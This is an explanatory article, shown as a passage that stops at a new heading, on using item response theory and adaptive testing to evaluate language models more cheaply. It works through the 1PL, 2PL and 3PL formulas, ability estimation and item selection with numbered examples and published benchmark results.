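# Item response theory and adaptive testing for evaluating language models, and what they cost

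## Why not simply average a language model's scores?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models take the right and wrong answers that many test takers give to many questions, and estimate each test taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong test takers from weak ones. An adaptive test uses such a model to choose each next question based on the answers so far. Testing organisations have used both IRT and adaptive testing on people for decades. Researchers now apply them to large language models, mostly in the hope of measuring each one with far fewer questions than usual.

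Language models are usually tested on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a collection of faults in real software for a model to repair. Testers call each question or task an item and each model that takes the test a subject. A saved checkpoint of a half-trained model can also be a subject. The response matrix is a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per subject and one column per item. A subject's accuracy is the average of its row, or the number of right answers divided by the number of items.

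Averaging is enough for many purposes. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues compared language models' average scores on Civil Comments, a set of online comments, with the abilities that the simplest IRT model assigns. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the language models identically. They agree because, in the simplest IRT model, ability depends only on the total score once every language model has answered every item. The case against averaging therefore has to rest on situations where language models answered different items, the test is short, or some items deserve more weight than others.

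Long tests are expensive because a model has to answer every item and each answer has to be marked. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks of hundreds of thousands of questions that can occupy high-performance computers for hours, days or even weeks per model. Marking may add hundreds of hours of human work, or thousands of dollars if a language model acts as judge. For benchmarks whose tasks take many steps, such as reading files and running commands, *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. The obvious way to save time and money is to ask fewer questions, but that creates problems for the plain average.

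### What the average hides

If a model would get 70 per cent of an unlimited supply of similar items right, its score on a random 100 of them will typically miss that figure by about 4.6 percentage points, and on 1,000 by about 1.4. Halving the error takes four times as many items. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over a broader population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about the fixed set and runs all of it can ignore this sampling error, but someone who drops items to save money has to estimate even the benchmark accuracy.

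A small invented response matrix shows how bad the luck can be. A 1 marks a right answer, and the four models, from most to least able, are A, B, C and D.

| Subject | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

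Items 1 and 2 are trivial, and items 3, 4 and 5 get steadily harder. Item 6 has a wrong answer key, so the two better models lose the point by answering correctly, while the two weaker ones gain it. As a result, B and C get the same score.

There are twenty ways to cut the test to three items. B beats C on six of them, loses on six and ties on eight. B scores 100 per cent on items 1, 2 and 3, but only 33 per cent on items 1, 5 and 6, which puts it last, behind D. Items 3, 4 and 5 rank all four models correctly, at 100, 67, 33 and 0 per cent, although the full test did not. These three well-chosen items did better than all six because the average gives trivial, mislabelled and informative items the same weight.

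The example is contrived. Real models sometimes miss easy items and get hard ones right by luck, and nobody tells the tester which answer keys are wrong. But real benchmarks do contain many items that don't help rank models. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. On 8 per cent of the items, every text-generating model gave the same answer, in most cases the right one. Running such items costs money and cannot change how those models rank against each other. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) examined an older collection of 29 language datasets and found that 4 per cent of items had only right or only wrong answers. In one of the datasets, NewsQA, about 16 per cent of the items got no right answer from any model.

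Wrong answer keys are rarer but do more harm, because they reward the wrong models. Land and Bikel searched for items on which stronger models agree less with the official answer than weaker ones do. One such item is about business etiquette in Japan, and its official answer includes the claim that women there are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of the 200 items they ranked as most suspect, 95 per cent were mislabelled according to labels that a language model had compiled from the verdicts of several strong models. The figure is therefore evidence of agreement among good models more than of truth. Faulty items do still appear to affect rankings, as *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leaderboard order shifts when the flagged tasks are removed.

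Averaging one item's scores across models is no safer than averaging one model's scores across items. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues point out in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* that if only 10 per cent of models get an item right, those may be the ablest 10 per cent or a scattering with no relation to ability. The first kind of item is just what a tester wants for telling good models from very good ones, while the second may be noise, yet both have the same pass rate.

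Even with a perfect answer key, equal differences in accuracy may not reflect equal differences in ability. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues imagine two quiz players, Ken with a skill of 4 and Burt with a skill of 2. A third of the questions have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. Suppose for simplicity that players answer every question below their skill correctly and none above it. Burt then scores one third and Ken two thirds. A new player with a skill of 5 is better than Ken but also scores two thirds, because the test has no questions with difficulties between 3 and 6.

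One could address these problems by weighting the items. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) write the general score as a weighted average, with each weight representing a problem's importance. Importance differs from difficulty, however, and they want a notion of quality that takes difficulty into account, so that a system that solves hard problems but fails easy ones is recognised as unusual. They do not argue that hard problems should simply count for more. Such a notion of quality requires some explanation of how answers come about.

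### A model of the answers, and a test that adapts

IRT assumes that each subject has a hidden ability and each item has a few hidden properties, the most important being difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The next section gives the formula. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and item properties that make the observed response matrix most probable, or nearly so. In a version that lets items differ in how well they separate subjects, items 1 and 2 of the small matrix would have almost no influence on the ranking, and the fit would show that subjects who do better on the other items tend to do worse on item 6.

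The larger gain is that subjects no longer need to answer the same items. If one model gets half of a hard set right and another gets half of an easy set right, they have the same accuracy but different abilities, and a tester who knows the items' difficulties can place both models on one scale. However, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that fitting the scale to a different set of systems or problems may give different values.

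When subjects can answer different items, the tester can choose which items to give each one. Song and Flach (2021) explain in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing* that a student who has just failed a simple question will reveal little by attempting a much harder one. Similarly, a model that solves olympiad problems would reveal little by adding two-digit numbers. An adaptive test therefore uses items whose outcome is uncertain and updates its estimate of the subject's ability after every answer.

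This happens in two phases, whose costs must be considered separately. In calibration, many subjects answer many items, and a model fitted to their answers estimates the properties of each item. The calibrated items form an item bank. Truong and colleagues calibrated more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets on the answers of 183 language models. In testing, a new subject answers a selection of items from the bank, while the item properties stay fixed. The savings come during testing. Calibration needs a large response matrix, which is expensive to produce unless someone has already produced it for another purpose.

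### From school tests to language models

The older approach to test scores, classical test theory, goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. It treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, and it usually assumes the typical error is the same size for everyone. That is implausible, because a test full of easy questions measures weak students more precisely than strong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues name this problem as a major motive for IRT. Classical theory also makes the measures of item difficulty and student ability depend on each other. It defines an item's difficulty as the share of examinees who pass it, so the item looks easier when a stronger class takes the test, and a student looks weaker on a harder test.

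Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, set out a theory of the hidden trait behind test scores in 1952. The survey *Item Response Theory* (2021) traces what followed. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which items differ only in difficulty. Lord and Melvin Novick published a general framework in 1968, and in the same volume Allan Birnbaum introduced the two- and three-parameter models that educational testing still uses. The models became widely used only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had the computing power to fit them. Computers also made it practical to choose each person's questions one at a time, and by 1984 David Weiss and Gage Kingsbury were writing about computerized adaptive testing as a way to measure students.

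Machine learning researchers began using item response theory late. In a 2016 study, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated 128 classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as the subjects and individual data points as the items. They added artificial subjects that were always right, always wrong or purely random to help interpret the fitted values.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, brought IRT to language processing, using people's answers to calibrate the items. They took 180 pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About 1,000 crowd workers labelled each half of the set. After discarding items that fitted the model badly or didn't distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones, they used the remaining 124 to estimate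 a neural network's ability relative to people's. On one group of easy pairs, the network's accuracy was 96.5 per cent, but its estimated ability was slightly below the human average. On a harder group, its accuracy was only 78.9 per cent, but its estimated ability was higher than that of 96 per cent of the workers. Compared with people, the network was therefore stronger on the harder pairs, even though its accuracy was higher on the easy ones.

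By 2021, researchers were calibrating items on answers from language models instead of crowd workers. Vania and colleagues used 18 models, each at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers. They found that Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO could still tell the best models apart, but that SNLI, the source of the sentence pairs used five years earlier, largely could not. Rodriguez and colleagues worked with 161 systems and 11,873 items from the reading test SQuAD 2.0. They drew pairs of separate samples from the items, ranked the systems on each, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by IRT ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy, especially for small samples, though the advantage was modest. They also simulated an adaptive test for new systems, but noted that the method needs each system's answer to each item, which often only the organisers of a leaderboard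 hold. Song and Flach tried adaptive testing with whole datasets as the items.

Many adaptive tests of large language models appeared in 2025 and 2026. Truong and colleagues built theirs into HELM, a public framework for evaluating language models, and released the calibrated difficulties. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive evaluation to answers scored on a continuous scale instead of as right or wrong. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies adaptive evaluation to medical benchmarks.

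## How does an item response model estimate ability?

Every test described above uses a formula for the probability that a given subject answers a given item correctly. To estimate a language model's ability, we use this formula to find the ability that best accounts for the model's answers. We assume for now that each item's properties are already known from calibration.

### The 1PL, 2PL and 3PL formulas

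The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), which many writers call the Rasch model, gives each subject an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty b. The chance P of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. A subject whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance. One unit above, the chance is 73 per cent, and two units above it is 88 per cent. One unit below, it is 27 per cent.

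Plotting P against θ gives the item characteristic curve, an S-shaped line that climbs from near 0 to near 1. In the 1PL, all the curves have the same shape, and a harder item's curve sits further to the right. The curves never cross, so if one item is harder than another for one subject, it is harder for every subject.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which multiplies the gap:

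P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve gets steeper as a increases, and its slope at θ = b is a/4. For example, if two items have difficulty 0, but one has a = 2 and the other a = 0.5, then as ability goes from −1 to 1, the chance of success rises from 12 to 88 per cent on the first item and only from 38 to 62 per cent on the second. The two curves cross, so the steeper item is the harder of the two for weak subjects and the easier for strong ones. Partchev (2004) says in *A visual guide to item response theory* that this property upsets some psychometricians. A negative a would mean that abler subjects do worse, as they did on the item with the wrong answer key in the small response matrix above. Testers normally discard such items.

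The three-parameter model (3PL) raises the floor of the curve from 0 to a value c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter c usually accounts for guessing. On a question with four options, even a subject who knows nothing should be right about a quarter of the time. At θ = b, the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, so an item with c = 0.2 gives a subject of matching ability a 60 per cent chance instead of 50. The US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) says c is typically below 0.3. Fitted values often fall below the rate for blind guessing, probably because weak test takers choose wrong options that look attractive. The 3PL is standard in some large human tests, including the US national school assessment, which uses it for multiple-choice items according to NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model*.

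Calling c a guessing parameter is a little misleading even for people. Partchev objects that it is people who guess, not items, and that some people guess more than others. The label is even less accurate for language models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the 3PL in an adaptive test called ATLAS, but caution that the floor may reflect memorised answers, a model's preference for certain answers, or the wording of the prompt.

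### What the formulas assume, and where zero is

All these formulas assume that a single number, ability, captures everything about a subject that affects its answers, and that subjects with higher ability are more likely to answer correctly. They also assume local independence, which means that among subjects of equal ability, getting one item right doesn't change the probability of getting another right. Answers to two items will still be correlated across subjects of different abilities, because the more able ones tend to get both right. Local independence fails if, for example, ten questions are about the same passage and a model that misreads it gets all ten wrong. A later section covers how well language models meet these assumptions.

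The data do not fix the zero of the ability scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b, and so every predicted chance, unchanged. In the 2PL and 3PL the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations gives the same predictions. *Item Response Theory* describes the usual remedy, which is to set the mean ability to 0 and its variance to 1. The Rasch formula above already fixes the unit by setting a to 1, so only its zero is arbitrary.

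Under the usual convention, a model with an ability of 1.2 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the subjects used to build the scale. It is not twice as able as a model at 0.6. Calibrating the same items on stronger models would lower its ability estimate.

### From answers to an ability

Write u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. An item with a right answer contributes P to the probability of the whole set of answers, and one with a wrong answer contributes 1 − P. Local independence allows one to multiply these together:

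L(θ) = product over items of P^u × (1 − P)^(1 − u)

This is the likelihood, L. The answers and the item properties are fixed, so L depends only on the ability, θ. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ at which L is highest.

Suppose a language model answers three Rasch items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, getting the first two right and the third wrong. At θ = 0 the chances of success are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the likelihood is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.27. At θ = 2 it is about 0.23. The likelihood peaks at about 0.33, where θ is about 0.80.

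Finding the peak doesn't require trying every value of θ. In the 2PL, the log-likelihood of a single answer changes with θ at the rate a(u − P), and at the peak these rates add up to zero. In the Rasch model, where a is 1, this happens when the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. In the example, the expected number is 1.50 at θ = 0 and 2.11 at θ = 1, and it reaches the actual number, 2, at about θ = 0.80.

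That estimate comes from three answers, so it can't be precise. Fisher information measures how precise it is. For one item, it is the average squared value of the rate a(u − P), taken over the answers a subject of ability θ might give. A right-or-wrong outcome with chance P has a variance of P(1 − P), which gives

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item's information peaks at θ = b, with the value a²/4. This is why a test should use items whose outcome is uncertain. A Rasch item gives 0.25 at its peak, 0.20 one unit away and 0.10 two units away. Doubling the discrimination raises the peak to 1, but the information falls off faster, to 0.07 two units away, which is less than the Rasch item gives at that distance.

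Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. At θ = 0.80 the three items contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, for a total of 0.58 and a standard error of about 1.31. A rough 95 per cent interval would run from −1.8 to 3.4, which covers most of the range in which abilities usually fall. If item difficulty perfectly matches ability, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 45 Rasch items, or 12 items with a discrimination of 2. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 Rasch items, or 100 with a discrimination of 2.

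Information also speeds up the search for the peak. At θ = 0, the example has 0.5 more right answers than expected and an information of 0.64. Newton's method divides the first number by the second to get a step of 0.78, and one more step reaches 0.80. In a textbook appendix, de Ayala contrasts this method with trial-and-error search, which is inefficient and doesn't provide a standard error. The online textbook chapter *Model estimation* suggests repeating the steps until the estimate changes by less than, say, 0.001.

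### When every answer is right

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of ability when a subject gets everything right. Raising θ always makes a perfect score more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and the estimate goes to infinity. If every answer is wrong, the estimate goes to minus infinity. This problem is common early in an adaptive test, and it always occurs after the first answer, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

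The common solution is to add a prior, which is an assumption about how abilities are distributed before anyone looks at the answers. It is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, a curve showing how plausible each ability is after the answers. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the peak of the posterior, and the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is its mean. For the three Rasch items, the estimates are:

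| Answers | Maximum likelihood | MAP | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Right, right, right | Infinite | 0.93 | 0.96 |

MAP and EAP nearly agree here because the posterior is almost symmetrical. Both lie well below the maximum likelihood estimate because the prior pulls them towards 0. The pull is strong with three items, since the prior carries as much information as four perfectly matched Rasch items, but it hardly matters after a hundred good items. When a short test measures a model much stronger than any in the calibration set, the prior pulls the estimate towards the average of those older models.

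*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses MAP estimates in its adaptive test. Li and colleagues use EAP during the test. They compute the reference abilities from the whole item bank with weighted likelihood estimation, which is maximum likelihood with a bias correction that keeps the estimate finite. For the perfect score in the example, this method would give an ability of about 2.3, well above the MAP and EAP estimates.

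The choice of estimator can affect how accurate a short test appears to be. When Li and colleagues switched the reference abilities to EAP, the average gap between short-test and whole-bank ability on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, fell from 0.157 to 0.087. Much of the apparent error on HellaSwag came from comparing two kinds of estimate rather than from having too few items. On the other four benchmarks, the switch changed the gap by less than 0.02 in either direction.

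### Do harder items earn more credit?

IRT is often explained as giving more credit for solving hard items than easy ones. Hofmann and colleagues write that a right answer to an easy item affects the estimate differently from a right answer to a difficult one. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder items and the second on the easier ones. Li and colleagues explain that success on difficult items is strong evidence of high ability, while success on easy items is expected.

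For a fixed set of items, this is not how the 1PL and 2PL work. One can rewrite the 2PL likelihood as

L(θ) = exp(θ × Σau) × exp(−Σabu) × product of (1 − P)

where Σ means a sum over the items. The answers u appear in two places. In the first factor they appear as Σau, the summed discriminations of the items the subject got right. In the second they appear together with the difficulties, but that factor doesn't contain θ. It makes the whole curve taller or shorter and leaves the peak where it was. The last factor doesn't depend on the answers at all. The estimate of ability therefore depends on the answers only through Σau, and in the Rasch model, where every a is 1, only through the number right. Statisticians call such a score sufficient. The same goes for MAP and EAP estimates, since a prior only multiplies the likelihood by another function of θ.

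In the Rasch example, a model that misses the easiest item and solves the two harder ones also gets an ability estimate of 0.80, although its answers are less likely (0.04 at the peak instead of 0.33). When two models get the same number of items right on the same test, the one that solved a harder item also failed an easier one. In the Rasch model, these two effects on the ability estimate cancel exactly.

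The table below gives maximum likelihood estimates of ability for each way of getting two of the three items right. The item difficulties stay at −1, 0 and 1, and only the model changes. The first 2PL column uses discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5, from the easiest item to the hardest, and the second reverses them. The 3PL column uses a = 1 and c = 0.25 for every item.

| Items answered right | Rasch | 2PL, easy item sharpest | 2PL, hard item sharpest | 3PL |
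|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and middle | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy and hard | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| Middle and hard | 0.80 | −0.92 | 1.91 | −0.52 |

In the 2PL, solving harder items raises the ability estimate more than solving the same number of easier ones only if the harder items also discriminate better. If the easiest item discriminates best, a language model that solves the harder pair scores two units lower than one that solves the easier pair.

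The 3PL has no such simple score, because an item's weight depends on the subject's ability. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the weight is 0.97 for an item two units below the subject's ability, 0.80 for a matched item and 0.35 for an item two units above. The weight falls because a right answer to a question far above the subject's ability may well be luck. If two items have the same a and c, the 3PL therefore gives less credit for the harder one, which is the opposite of the common explanation. The 0.6 gap between the two WinoGrande models must come from differences in the items' discriminations or floors. Li and colleagues also say that the harder items in their example discriminate better, and this part of their explanation can account for the gap.

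Item difficulty matters when subjects answer different items, as in an adaptive test. A subject who gets two of three items right has an estimated ability of 0.80 if the item difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, but 2.80 if they are 1, 2 and 3.

Allowing for guessing also has a price. The information of a 3PL item is

I(θ) = a² × ((1 − P) / P) × ((P − c) / (1 − c))²

For a = 1 and c = 0.25, item information peaks at 0.155, compared with 0.25 when c = 0, and the peak is at an ability about 0.3 above b. A tester therefore needs about 60 per cent more such items for the same precision. Partchev also warns that the 3PL likelihood can have more than one peak, so a search that starts in the wrong place may return the wrong ability.

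### Which model fits language models?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the 1PL, 2PL, 3PL and four-parameter (4PL) models. The 4PL caps the probability of a correct answer below 1, for items that even the best subjects sometimes miss. The paper fits all four to each of eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 language models. These benchmarks test whether language models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, and an answer counts as correct if the benchmark rewards it.

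A statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and the fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. The 2PL also had a better AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes each added parameter, than the 1PL on every benchmark. BIC penalizes parameters more heavily, and the 1PL had the better BIC on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of BIC's penalty, and they keep the 2PL because a tester can use differences in discrimination to choose items.

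That choice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. The 2PL adds between 200 and 1,300 parameters to a fit on about 170 models, and tests of this kind are reliable only when there are many subjects. The items are very unlikely to be equally sharp, but 170 models may not be enough to estimate how sharp each one is.

The 3PL and 4PL offered little improvement over the 2PL. The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge passes some answers regardless of what the model does, which would put a floor on the probability of passing. The 4PL was never the best model, and on several benchmarks the software failed to find its best fit.

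Li and colleagues had far more subjects, over 3,000 language models, and found that the usefulness of the 3PL depends on the benchmark. They ran ATLAS with each item response model and measured how well the short tests estimated a language model's accuracy on the full benchmark. The figures below are for their strictest precision target.

| Benchmark | 3PL: accuracy error | 3PL: items used | 2PL: accuracy error | 2PL: items used |
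|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.023 | 48 | 0.049 | 61 |
| ARC | 0.032 | 89 | 0.068 | 135 |
| HellaSwag | 0.020 | 41 | 0.035 | 81 |
| GSM8K | 0.039 | 70 | 0.036 | 100 |
| WinoGrande | 0.048 | 70 | 0.025 | 198 |

The 3PL had roughly half the error of the 2PL on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, and it used fewer items on both. The two performed similarly on GSM8K. That fits the idea that the 3PL's advantage comes from accounting for guessing, since a language model has to produce the answer to a GSM8K question as a number and can rarely guess it. The WinoGrande result doesn't fit, because the 2PL had the smaller error even though the questions have only two options and guessing should matter most there. However, the 2PL also used almost three times as many items on WinoGrande, which makes the comparison hard to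 interpret.

The most favourable report on the 4PL is *Lost in Benchmarks?* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025). They used neural networks to estimate abilities and item properties from 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items, and found that their method worked best with four parameters. This version correctly predicted 80.0 per cent of held-back answers, against at most 72.1 per cent for 4PL models fitted by conventional methods. But a rival neural network that extends the one-parameter model reached 79.7 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from the networks and not from the extra parameters. With only 12 models, each item has at most 12 answers from which to estimate four properties.

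The 2PL looks like the reasonable default for a tester with a couple of hundred calibration models. The 3PL is worth trying on multiple-choice benchmarks when thousands of models are available, because an item's floor, the chance that a very weak model answers it correctly, can be estimated only from the responses of weak models.

### Several abilities, and scores between right and wrong

A benchmark may call on more than one ability. The multidimensional 2PL replaces the single product aθ with a sum:

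P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)))

Each item has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d sets how easy the item is overall. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The directions of the abilities are now arbitrary, as well as the zero and the unit. One could replace "mathematics" and "reading" with two mixtures of them and predict the same answers. As *Item Response Theory* explains, testers choose the directions by specifying in advance which items measure which ability, or by looking for the solution in which each item depends on as few abilities as possible.

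An item response model with more abilities fits better but needs more data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all eight safety benchmarks together, a single ability was clearly worse than two or three at predicting the answers of language models left out of the fit. But the larger fits had up to about 25,000 parameters for only 134 language models, so their main analysis gave each language model a separate ability on each benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues also got better results from a separate one-ability model for each of their six benchmarks than from multidimensional models or a single ability for all six.

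Many tasks, such as summarising or translating, produce a score between 0 and 1 instead of a right or wrong answer. Psychometricians have had models for continuous scores since the 1970s, but some of these complicate the information formula, and those based on the beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1 without adjustment. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* keeps the Rasch curve but uses it to predict the average score, μ, instead of the chance of success. Actual scores follow a normal distribution around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), so they vary most when μ is near 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1. The noise level k has one value for each combination of dataset and scoring method, and it corresponds to 1/a².

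The information of an item is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, which matches the formula for right-or-wrong answers. The exact expression has another term, because the amount of scatter also provides some information about ability. Leaving that term out can only make the stated standard error too large. It doesn't change which item is most informative as long as k is below one half, as it was in eight of the nine cases tested. A bell curve allows impossible scores below 0 or above 1, but this is less of a problem because the variance shrinks near those limits. Since items differ only in difficulty, this is a continuous version of the Rasch model, and it can't give more weight to the items that separate language models best.

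## How does an adaptive test choose the next question?

Once calibration has fixed the item properties, an adaptive test runs a short loop. The most common version is:

```
estimate = 0
repeat
    compute the information of every unused item at the current estimate
    give the subject the item with the most information
    mark the answer
    update the estimate and its standard error, using all answers so far
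until the standard error reaches its target
      or the number of items reaches its limit
```

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to six safety benchmarks. The loop stops only after a fixed number of items.

The average ability of the calibration models, 0, is a reasonable first guess for a subject nobody has tested. Because every test starts from this guess, every subject gets the same first item. Hofmann and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of the model OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag. The early checkpoints got the first item wrong and were given an easier one next, while the later checkpoints got it right and were given a harder one. A tester who already has a better guess, such as the previous checkpoint's ability, could start there instead. In *Computerized adaptive testing*, Antal, Erős and Imre (2010) start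 with five items that cover all levels of difficulty, and adapt only after that.

### Four answers, step by step

A Rasch item is most informative when its difficulty matches the current ability estimate. If the bank has Rasch items of every difficulty and the tester uses a standard normal prior, the estimate starts at 0, so the first item has difficulty b = 0.

The subject gets it right. At an ability of 0, the expected number of right answers was 0.5, so the actual number is 0.5 higher. The information is 1 from the prior plus 0.25 from the item, so a Newton step of 0.5 / 1.25 moves the MAP estimate from 0 to 0.40. Its standard error is

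SE = 1 / √(1 + ΣP(1 − P))

where the 1 again comes from the prior. At 0.40 the item contributes 0.24, so the standard error falls from 1 to 0.90.

The next item therefore has b = 0.40, and the subject gets it wrong. The number of right answers is now 0.5 lower than expected, and the information is 1 + 0.24 + 0.25, or 1.49. The estimate drops by about 0.33, to 0.07. Without the prior, the estimate would be 0.20, halfway between the difficulties of the two items, and the prior pulls it most of the way from there back to 0.

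If the subject gets the next two items right, the test continues like this:

| Item difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 0.07 | Right | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.35 | Right | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Each answer moves the estimate less than the one before, because more evidence has already accumulated. After four items, the standard error is still almost three quarters of its starting value.

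The share of correct answers is not a useful score on an adaptive test, because under the Rasch model both strong and weak subjects get about half the questions right when the difficulty matches their ability.

### How many items does the test need?

Since a perfectly matched item has information a²/4, the number of such items needed for a given standard error, ignoring the prior, is

n = 4 / (a² × SE²)

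The last column of this table shows what happens if every item is three units too hard or too easy.

| Target standard error | Matched, a = 1 | Matched, a = 1.5 | Three units off, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 20 | 246 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 45 | 554 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 178 | 2,214 |

An item whose difficulty is three units away from the model's ability gives about a fifth as much information as a matched one (0.045 instead of 0.25), so a test made of such items has to be more than five times as long to be equally precise. Even in an adaptive test, halving the error takes four times as many items.

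A real test can't match its first items perfectly to the test-taker's ability, because that ability is unknown at the start. For the Rasch model, Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, proved that this early mismatch makes no difference in the long run. If the bank has items of every difficulty, the variance of the ability estimate after n items approaches 4/n, the same as if the tester had known the ability in advance and matched every item to it.

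Matching difficulty to ability saves only about two fifths of the items for an average subject and two thirds for an extreme one, compared with a fixed test of Rasch items whose difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the fixed test needs about 74 items for a subject at ability 0 and about 134 for a subject at 3. A perfectly matched test needs 45 in either case.

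Using even fewer items at the same precision requires choosing items with higher discrimination. Li and colleagues aimed for a standard error of 0.1 on HellaSwag and used 41 items on average. By the formula above, that requires a typical discrimination of about 3, even if every item's difficulty perfectly matches the model's ability. This gain is possible only when the items in a bank differ in discrimination. Among the benchmarks Spagliardi and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of discrimination ranged from 46 per cent of the mean on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, to 97 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, which tests knowledge related to biological weapons.

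### When the most informative item is a bad choice

Choosing the item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate is the oldest selection rule and probably the most popular. Information is proportional to a², so the rule favours items with high discrimination. Items with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so the rule rarely selects them. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, using another group's annotations of its errors. Their adaptive tests of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

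The rule is weak early in the test, when the ability estimate may be far from the truth. According to *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules*, this is because Fisher information measures only how well an item separates neighbouring abilities, and because the rule assumes the estimate is already close. The problem is worst for very sharp items, whose information falls fastest as ability moves away from their difficulty.

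Chang and Ying show how badly this could go in theory with a test whose successive items have discriminations of 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. With some probability, the estimate stays more than one unit below the true ability, however long the test runs. A few unlucky answers at the start push the estimate down, and each later item discriminates so strongly that a right answer hardly moves it back up. No real bank contains such items, and Chang and Ying prove that the estimate reaches the true ability if the discriminations stay within fixed limits and each item's difficulty matches the current estimate.

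One remedy is to save the most discriminating items for later. The a-stratified method sorts the bank into layers by discrimination, starts with the least discriminating layer, and within each layer picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate. Chang and Ying note that using items in ascending order of discrimination can substantially improve efficiency. That makes sense when highly discriminating items are scarce. But a tester who needs 30 items from a bank of thousands may have enough of them for the whole test, and starting with less discriminating items could waste part of it.

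### Rules that allow for a poor estimate

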